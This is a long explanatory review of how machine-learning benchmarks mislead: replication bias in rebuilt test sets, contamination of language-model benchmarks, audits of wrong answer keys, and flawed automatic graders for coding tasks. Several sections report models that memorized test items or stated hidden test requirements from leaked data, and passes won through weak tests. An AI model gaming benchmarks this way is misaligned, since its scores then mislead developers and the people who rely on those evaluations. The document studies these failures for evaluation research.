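Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. They explain the mistake with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, while the coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in B that behave like those in A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the B coins that land heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so, so a large enough pile will yield plenty of "matches". If these coins are flipped again, they land heads only half the time. The first ten flips can't be used to detect this because they were used to select the coins.

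About ten workers rated each candidate image, so its measured selection frequency could easily be 10 or 20 points away from the share that a very large crowd would give it. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered for recognisability, whereas the Flickr candidates were a raw pool with many unclear pictures. If a candidate and an ImageNet image both measured 0.75, the candidate was more likely to be a worse picture that its raters had happened to score too high. Matching the two on measured frequency therefore filled the rebuilt test set with images that were harder than their scores suggested, even though the measurement error of each image averaged zero.

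Using more raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues analyse a simplified case where the copy mixes images like the original's with images like the raw pool's. For the distributions they plot, the share of images like the raw pool's falls from 29% with ten raters per image to 9% with 40.

They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the copies 80.7%, so the copy, which had appeared to lead by two points, trailed by 4.5. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the new workers were better paid and had to have a good record. Since the change of workers could also have caused the reversal, the team went back to the first study's raw data. Matching with five raters per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts. When some raters selected the images and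 others judged the result, the selecting raters' figures were 2 to 3 points too high.

Reweighting the copy to match the original on the new selection frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same bias remained because there were only forty raters. The jackknife, a standard technique that estimates bias from how the result changes when raters are left out one at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the raters' noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01, which no longer differs reliably from 1.

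About 8 of the 11.7 points thus came from a selection effect inside the experiment that was supposed to check the benchmark. Selection may also explain part of the other 3.6, because the correction ignores differences in how readily raters select any image, and because the original images had passed two generations of raters while the new images had passed only one. Wrong labels in the original ImageNet are a separate source of error that remains in both calculations. True distribution shift or overfitting could account for anywhere from almost nothing to about five points.

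### Copies of language-model benchmarks

Language models can develop an adaptivity gap more directly, because they train on text from the internet, where the test questions often appear. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for such a gap in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems that mirrors GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took that many. The team then discarded problems until the distribution of answer sizes also matched. An answer's size can be measured without noise, so this filter could not introduce the error that noise had caused in the ImageNet copy.

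The team also checked the difficulty afterwards with new human trials. People asked to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people working under a time limit solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance, and the test could have missed a modest difference in difficulty in either direction.

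The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost almost nothing and some Claude models did slightly better. On ImageNet, by contrast, all models' scores fell together. Harder problems would have lowered the scores of all models of similar ability, so the uneven drops suggest that some developers' models had memorized parts of the original test. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Overfitted models could still reason, and Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems despite losing 6 points.

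Copies of older benchmarks remain uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed improve on an older version, and they advise anyone who makes such a benchmark to report results on both versions. Many recent successors also change too much to count as copies. For example, *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests generated from research papers posted between April and September 2024 and pairs them with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two public multiple-choice exams. Using recent papers makes leakage less likely, but answering a question built from a fragment of a physics paper is a different task from answering an exam question. Only differences between models' score gaps, not the size of any one model's gap, could therefore point to overfitting.

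The same difficulty affects Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which scored one set of coding models on both an old and a new version of its benchmark in October.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
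| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models started near 50%, so a uniform increase in difficulty would lower their scores by about the same amount. But the drops range from 9 to 26 points, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last while the other five keep their order. Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and the grading is stricter. The large drops may reflect overfitting to the old version, but they may also reflect weaknesses that only the larger tasks expose. The drops combine the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, and the design doesn't separate them.

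Newly written tasks can also widen the gaps between models' scores. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (May 2026) reported that leading models' scores fell within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of programming tasks, but spanned 70 points on DeepSWE, a newly written set. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. By November, DeepSWE was no longer new. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran 89 of its tasks in a modified form called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the solutions and tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

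With 89 tasks, each of those scores could have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Comparing the same tasks before and after modification reduces the uncertainty about the drops, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. No one seems to have checked whether the modified tasks are harder for people too, as was done for the arithmetic problems in GSM1k.

### Direct evidence of leaked items

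A lower score on a rebuilt benchmark can always be attributed to the new version being harder, but that can't explain a model reproducing text it could only have learned from the test. In one task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work, the model has to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but hidden tests check for them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges exactly when asked to list its instructions. According to an automatic judge, the model also mentioned hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

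The same paper looked for leaked items in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It let each model keep writing after answering a question, and some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The paper counts an item as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer match, then rescores each model with no credit for leaked items. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first of the four to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5 points, and the other two lose less than 1.5 points each.

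Rescoring gives leaked items zero credit, so the new score is a lower bound, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. On GSM8K, an arithmetic test, 80.1% of the items leaked, and ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. But those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of items with no detected leak, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right. The same calculation for OpenBookQA, a science quiz, gives 97%, against an original score of 98.6%. Leakage may therefore have added only a few points on these two tests, or the remaining items may also have leaked without the model ever writing them out. The paper proves that test items entered the training data, but its new ranking depends on the zero-credit rule, and only newly written versions of the tests could show how far ERNIE's ability falls short of its scores.

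### Whether a stable ranking is enough

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the ranking of models was always the useful part of a benchmark. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and points out that they drove progress even though researchers broke the basic rule of keeping test sets locked away. Rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar. A researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, and for that purpose a test that scores every model 11 points too high does no harm.

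For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same scale. They took images from a noisy web crawl and selected them by caption text, with no human check. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each design improved on earlier ones by a similar amount. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* mentions a related theoretical result, that noisy labels need not spoil a comparison between models. This is consistent with the arithmetic for wrong answer keys, provided the errors are random.

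The ImageNot experiment compared designs that had all trained on the same data, but language models train on different and mostly undisclosed data. Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings, because a worse model may score higher if its training prepared it better for the test. The essay proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. This would make the comparison fairer for researchers, but customers need to know how the model performs as sold. Hardt also sees a weakness in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

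Recent results, including ERNIE, SWE-2 and *SWE-ABS* (2026), support these doubts. *SWE-ABS* regraded existing solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using stricter tests. The top five systems lost 14.6 points on average, the leader dropped to fifth and the third-placed system dropped to eighth. All of the top 30 changed rank, though systems with similar scores swap places easily because a score near 75% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of almost 4 points. Still, the stable rankings of the ImageNet era are weak grounds for trusting a language-model leaderboard unless a fresh test has confirmed its order.

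Some users need to know how well a model performs, which even a perfect ranking can't show. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm for detecting a rare disease, which is useful only if it finds enough cases and raises few enough false alarms among the patients it will serve. The best of five such algorithms may still be too poor to use. Comparisons with humans also depend on how well the models perform, not just how they rank. In an initial check by Recht and colleagues, the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models were not noticeably harder for humans, so a claim that machines had overtaken people could be true on only one version of the test.

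Safety thresholds raise the same problem. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete half of some set of hazardous tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads both versions of FrontierCode, but it scores 54.6% on one and 45.5% on the other, so it would reach a 50% threshold on that kind of test in only one version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. SWE-bench Verified had served to measure progress in autonomous software engineering, which OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Contamination would trigger such a threshold too early, which is at least the safer error. A test that is harder than the real tasks, as the ImageNet copy was harder than its original, would trigger it too late.

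## Audits of answer keys

People have to work through a benchmark's questions again to find out whether its recorded answers are right, because rebuilding the benchmark doesn't show this. There are often thousands of questions. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam for language models, has more than 14,000 in 57 fields, and Stanford AI Lab considers it prohibitively expensive to check every item in a modern benchmark by hand. Auditors therefore either check a random sample, which shows how common errors are, or use AI models to flag the answers most likely to be wrong and check only those, which finds more errors for the same effort.

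### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a classifier, such as an image-recognition model, to flag labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions. The auditor first collects predicted probabilities for every test item from a version of the model that was not trained on that item. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class on items labelled with it. Suppose the threshold for cheetahs is 70%. If the model gives an image labelled "tiger" an 85% chance of showing a cheetah and a 5% chance of showing a tiger, the method flags the image as a probable cheetah with the wrong label.

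Counting such cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The auditor then takes the probability of each item's recorded label and subtracts the highest probability among the other classes, which gives −80 percentage points for the supposed tiger. The auditor flags the items with the lowest results, up to the estimated number of errors. The estimate assumes that an item's chance of being mislabeled depends only on its true class, so a blurred photograph of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

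*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two sets with the most flags, where they reviewed a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). In ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the images.

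The ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same when Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors they had found. To see when it would change, they looked at the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On the original labels of these images, the large network NASNet came first and the small network ResNet-18 came last. On the corrected labels, NASNet came 29th and ResNet-18 came first. The team then raised the share of mislabelled images in the test by randomly deleting correctly labelled ones. When that share had risen from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels.

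Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models learn to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. The choice of images probably contributed to the reversal too. ResNet-50 supplied the predictions used to flag ImageNet images, and an image entered this group of 1,428 only if the workers preferred the label the method suggested. Models similar to ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10, between two versions of the VGG network, depends on only 18 corrected images.

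### Agreement among models against the key

Language models can check a key more directly. If several strong models all give the same answer and it isn't the recorded one, the key is suspect. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this rule that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published in December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61 of them. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models.

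One disputed question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with an answer key is weaker evidence that the key is wrong if the models often make the same mistakes. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and the models unanimously contradict 40% of these, which flags 1.2% of all questions. If they also unanimously contradict correct keys on 0.1% of all questions, 92% of the flagged keys are wrong, but this share falls to 19% if they do so on 5% of all questions.

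Hard medical questions come closer to the second case. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On MedXpertQA, a very difficult test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of these unanimous answers contradicted the key, which flagged 23% of all the questions as possible key errors. Even if one in ten answers in the key were wrong and all of them were flagged, most of the flags would be false. The perfect result on MMLU is therefore weak evidence about harder exams, where strong models are more likely to choose the same wrong option.

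### Item response theory

Unanimity also misses wrong keys that only the better models contradict. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can use the difference between strong and weak models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied it to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some consist of factual multiple-choice questions. In the others, called preference benchmarks, a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request.

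The theory gives the probability that a model's answer matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability increases, with steepness a. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. The value of d should be near 1 if the key is right, because a strong enough model will find the correct answer, and near 0 if the key is wrong, because stronger models should match it less often.

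Land and Bikel first dropped 1,822 items that could not help the analysis, mostly because all the ordinary language models gave the same answer. They then estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each of the remaining 19,164 items: one with d set to 1, which can only rise with ability, and one with d set to 0, which can only fall. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better.

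Suppose 50% of weak models, 30% of middling ones and 10% of strong ones match the key on an item, and the three groups are equally large. The best-fitting curve that doesn't fall as models get stronger is a flat line at 30%, which gives the models' answers an average log-likelihood of −0.611. A falling curve can pass through all three percentages, which raises the average to −0.543. The difference of 0.068 is the item's score. A positive score means the key is probably wrong, and auditors can review items in order of their scores.

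To test the method, Land and Bikel needed to know which keys were wrong. Having people check 20,000 items was impractical, so they used GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key and classified the key as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding the subjective items, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items had wrong keys. A simple count of how many of the ten best models contradicted the key gave 91.5%. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the 874 items with positive scores as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items.

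These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel barely changed the order of suspect items, but many models may still share mistakes, which would affect both the scores and the classifications used to check them. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors but sometimes accepted a key that they would have called subjective.

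The method can also flag a tricky question whose key is correct. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option, the curve falls just as it does for a wrong key. Land and Bikel think this happened with six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science exam, though they assumed without checking that its keys were correct. They treat a high score as a reason to review an item, not to change its key. The method also needs many models. With only seven, 71% of the top 100 items had wrong keys, compared with 75% when items were ranked by a simple count of disagreements.

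### Estimating the share of wrong keys

If an expert checks 100 randomly chosen items and finds six wrong keys, the 95% interval for the benchmark's error rate runs from about 2% to 13%. Wrong keys could explain a three-point lead if the rate were 13%, but not if it were 2%. The expert would need to check about 2,200 items to narrow the interval to one percentage point either side. If the 100 items were instead the ones a model had flagged as suspect in a benchmark of 1,000, six wrong keys would show only that the error rate is at least 0.6%, because the other 900 items might have no errors or dozens.

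To estimate how many errors their flags had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, one flagged and one unflagged from each class where possible. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, the total error rate is 0.11 × 41% + 0.89 × 16%, or about 19%, compared with 6% from the flags alone. The new figure is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, mostly because of the unflagged images. Auditors should therefore start with the flagged items if they want to repair a benchmark, but review mostly unflagged items if they want to estimate its error rate.

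Audits of ImageNet can also be checked against complete relabelling, because people in two separate projects relabelled all 50,000 images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the results to study images that many classifiers get wrong. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group missed. An auditor who applied the 61% figure to the whole set would overestimate the error rate more than fivefold. These images make up less than 4% of the set, so they include only about a fifth of its wrong labels.

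The other flagging rules miss many errors too. EconoTimes reports that the comparison by Yue and Vance included 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had found, and that the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of them.

| Source | Flagging rule | Flagged items with errors | Share of all errors that the rule flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Confident learning | 41% | About a quarter |
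| Guo | All 66 classifiers miss the label | 61% | About a fifth |
| EconoTimes, on Yue and Vance | Twelve models agree on another answer | All 63 settled cases | 40% of the errors already known |
| Land and Bikel | A falling curve fits better | 81% | A little over half |

The definition of an error differs between rows. For example, Land and Bikel's figures include subjective items and rely on GPT-5.4's classifications. Still, even the best of these rules missed more than 40% of errors.

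The earlier expert review of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), randomly sampled 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked all 5,700, consulting the original source where they could find it, and the checked questions became the dataset MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of them had errors, but this figure gives every subject equal weight. The estimate for MMLU as a whole is 6.49%, which is lower because the subjects with the highest error rates tend to be small. In virology, 57% of the questions were flawed. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong key, and most of the other flawed ones were unclear.

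Even a random sample gives the wrong error rate if the reviewers make mistakes. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, estimated the number of duplicates in a list of restaurants from small samples checked by Mechanical Turk workers. With few workers, the estimate was close to the true number only because entries wrongly marked as duplicates offset the duplicates missing from the samples. As more workers checked the samples and corrected those mistakes, the estimate became less accurate.

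Chung and colleagues propose estimating how many errors remain from several imperfect reviews. Each new reviewer finds fewer new errors than the one before, and the rate of decline indicates how many are left. The simplest version needs only two reviews. The experts behind MMLU-Redux found 85 wrong keys, unanimity among the twelve models found 63, and 34 were on both lists. If unanimity catches 40% of wrong keys in general, as it did for the 85, the total is about 63 / 0.40, or 158, which is 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are easy for both experts and models to spot, and this overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they are. False alarms raise the estimate, because each usually comes from only one reviewer and so looks like an error that reviewers rarely find, which suggests that many more remain. To limit this, Chung and colleagues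 count changes in the reviewers' majority verdict instead of individual reports.

### Effects on scores and rankings

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred unpublished problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), on 12 June the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so the errors affected 147 problems, or 42%.

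A model has to produce its own answer to a FrontierMath problem, usually a number or a formula, and will almost never match a wrong key by chance. If no model could have earned credit on any of the 147 flawed problems, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original version. Corrections like these should therefore raise scores considerably but have less effect on how models rank.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and examined the 107 that all twelve missed. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the recorded one. Some of these questions have misprinted options. Others depend on whether a qualified finding in a medical abstract counts as "yes" or "maybe".

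A question that every model fails lowers every score but can't change the order. Removing the 107 questions would multiply each score by 3,076/2,969, which would raise the best model's score from 88.3% to 91.5%. Correcting the keys instead could change the order, because it can reveal real differences between models that the wrong keys had hidden. If eight models gave the right answer to a question and four gave another wrong one, only the eight would gain a mark.

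Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the models they were testing, check the answer keys for the 107 questions and for another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 and 60 of the 445. Removing these 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models. Nobody checked the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models matched the key, so any wrong keys that matched the models' own mistakes would have gone undetected.

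MMLU-Redux seems to show larger effects on rankings, but these depend on very few questions. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all 100 virology questions and tied for first on the 43 without errors. The models tied for first got 40 of those 43 right and the next group got 39, so the change in rank could easily be due to chance.

Reward models score other models' responses during training. Land and Bikel found that one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, chose the recorded answer on 78% of preference items with suspect keys, while its peers averaged 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a 40-point advantage in matching them adds two points to the score. The advantage may come from leaked items, tuning to the benchmark, or the same rules of thumb that produced the wrong labels.

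### Questions with no single right answer

Some questions have two good answers or none, so an auditor can't fix them by replacing one key with another. MMLU-Redux has separate categories for these, as well as for unclear questions and unclear options. Its professional law questions assume US law without always stating this. One question concerns the extent to which people in Ethiopia considered their political parties corrupt in 2013, and two reputable sources disagree on the answer.

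ImageNet's label error rate depends heavily on how auditors treat photographs of several objects. Guo counts a label as right if the object it names is in the picture, which gives the figure of 11.1%. Another 30% of the images show more than one labelled object. If these also counted as errors, because the image doesn't determine which object a model should name, the rate would be about 41%. Northcutt and colleagues' experts counted an image as an error if both the recorded label and the model's suggestion fitted it. Without such images, their estimate falls from 19% to about 9%, close to the result of the full relabelling. The two relabelling projects agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

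An evaluator can drop ambiguous items or accept several answers to each. Dropping them makes the test less representative if users also ask ambiguous questions. Accepting several answers raises scores and makes the test easier to pass by guessing. Land and Bikel point out that ambiguous items do less harm in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, a model gains a mark on each such item if it happens to share the labeller's preference.

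### Corrections that follow the models' mistakes

Checking only the keys that a model contradicts can replace one bias with another. Suppose 60 keys in a test of 1,000 items are wrong. A model gives the right answer on 40 of these items and matches the wrong key on the other 20. It is marked right on 880 items, including those 20, but its true number of correct answers is 860 + 40, or 900. An audit of the items marked wrong can restore the 40 lost marks but will not find the 20 undeserved ones. It would raise the score from 88% to 92%, when the true score is 90%.

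A model's suggestion can also influence the people who review it. Mechanical Turk workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study saw the recorded label next to the model's alternative and spent about five seconds on each image. They chose the alternative for 25% of the flagged images. Experts, who took more than a minute per image, chose it for 18% of the same images. The workers often accepted the model's label when neither label was right.

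Replacing human reviewers with more models can turn correct labels into wrong ones. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a committee of three AI judges that checked questions about images without seeing the recorded answer or the tested model's answer. In a sample of 100 cases that a person had also classified, the committee disputed 35 of the 37 wrong labels. It also disputed 12 of the 45 cases in which the label was correct and the model was wrong. Accepting every verdict would have removed about a quarter of the model's real mistakes from its record and added the judges' errors to the new answer key.

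Asking the same models to think again doesn't help much. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling them to argue the opposite side changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved documents with evidence against the answer had more effect, but still changed only 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. Human experts are a better check if they answer each question before seeing the key or the models' answers, and if they review unflagged items mixed in with the flagged ones.

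## Audits of automatic graders

Many tasks have no single correct answer. Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, and two good summaries of a report may not share a sentence. Benchmarks for these tasks therefore use an automatic grader, usually a set of software tests or a language model. An auditor who suspects an error in an answer key can look up the correct answer, but an auditor checking a grader has to judge whether particular outputs deserved their marks.

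### How hidden tests grade a program

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Someone requested a change or reported a problem, and a developer changed the code and added tests to confirm that the change worked. The model gets the request or report and the code from before the change, but not the tests that will grade its work. As OpenAI describes them, some tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

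The developer wrote these tests to check one particular solution, so they can misjudge others. They can reject a correct solution, for example because it prints a differently worded error message. These false failures lower the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct solutions that pass. The tests can also accept a wrong or incomplete solution, and these false passes lower the grader's specificity, the share of wrong solutions that fail. Neither sensitivity nor specificity measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

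### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the product of an audit. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review, which covered the 138 of those 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

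The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can also draw diagrams of programs, and a user complained that these diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests begin by importing it. The user's complaint doesn't mention that name. If a model fixes the diagrams using a function with a different name, the tests crash at the import before checking any diagrams, and the model fails the task.

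Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for behaviour the description leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer had fixed three reported problems at once. The model gets only one of the three reports, but the tests cover all three problems. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

### What the choice of tasks left out

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The choice of tasks also made false passes hard to find, because OpenAI had left out those that o3 passed reliably. This would have excluded any task with tests weak enough to accept almost anything.

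*SWE-ABS*, the project that regraded solutions with stricter tests, searched for false passes instead. It had GPT-5 write extra tests for the code that each repair affects. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, required changing how a program supplies a database password, and the new method accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, so it passed 25 solutions that fail if the password is stored as a number.

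The number of false passes an audit finds depends on how strict its tests are. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) also added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found 169 wrongly passed solutions among those then on the leaderboard. Its tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 solutions that *SWE-ABS* regraded. Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that its new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the original solution. It corrected those tests before counting rejections. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have given 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

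*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides a check on OpenAI's audit by looking for false failures across the whole benchmark. Two language models from different developers read each task's description and tests and judged whether some reasonable correct solution would fail. Both models flagged the same 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On tasks whose status was already known, all of them fairly clear cases, the pair had flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

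Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed, of which 61% passed. Some of the passing solutions are probably wrong, since loosening a fair test also lets bad solutions through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so the rerun is not a fully independent check of the flags.

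Both studies used the 30 leading submissions at the time, so their results can be combined into a rough estimate of the overall error. An average submission passes 368 of the 500 tasks. The stricter tests would remove 73 of these passes, and the looser ones would add up to 44. That leaves about 340, or 68%, compared with an official score of 74%. The score is only six points too high because the errors partly cancel, but the official tests grade nearly a quarter of the submission's solutions incorrectly. By this estimate, their sensitivity is 87% and their specificity only 55%.

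These figures probably overstate both errors, because the studies differ on what counts as an incomplete solution and what counts as an unfair test. In the Django example, the summary of the task in *SWE-ABS* doesn't mention numeric passwords. One reviewer could say that a careful programmer would have allowed for them, and another could say that the new test enforces an unstated requirement.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its pass rate of 80%

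When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after the audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents examined each task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

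The best pass rate on the same 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not find broken, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, because a task whose tests check too little counts as broken but is easier to pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents' review did so for 4.1% (about 30). Subtracting these tasks still leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other flaws by the engineers' count, or at least 26 by the agents'.

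Lucky guesses may explain more of the passes, because models and human developers follow many of the same conventions, and a model may choose the required name or wording without being told. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading submissions passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, compared with 88% of the others.

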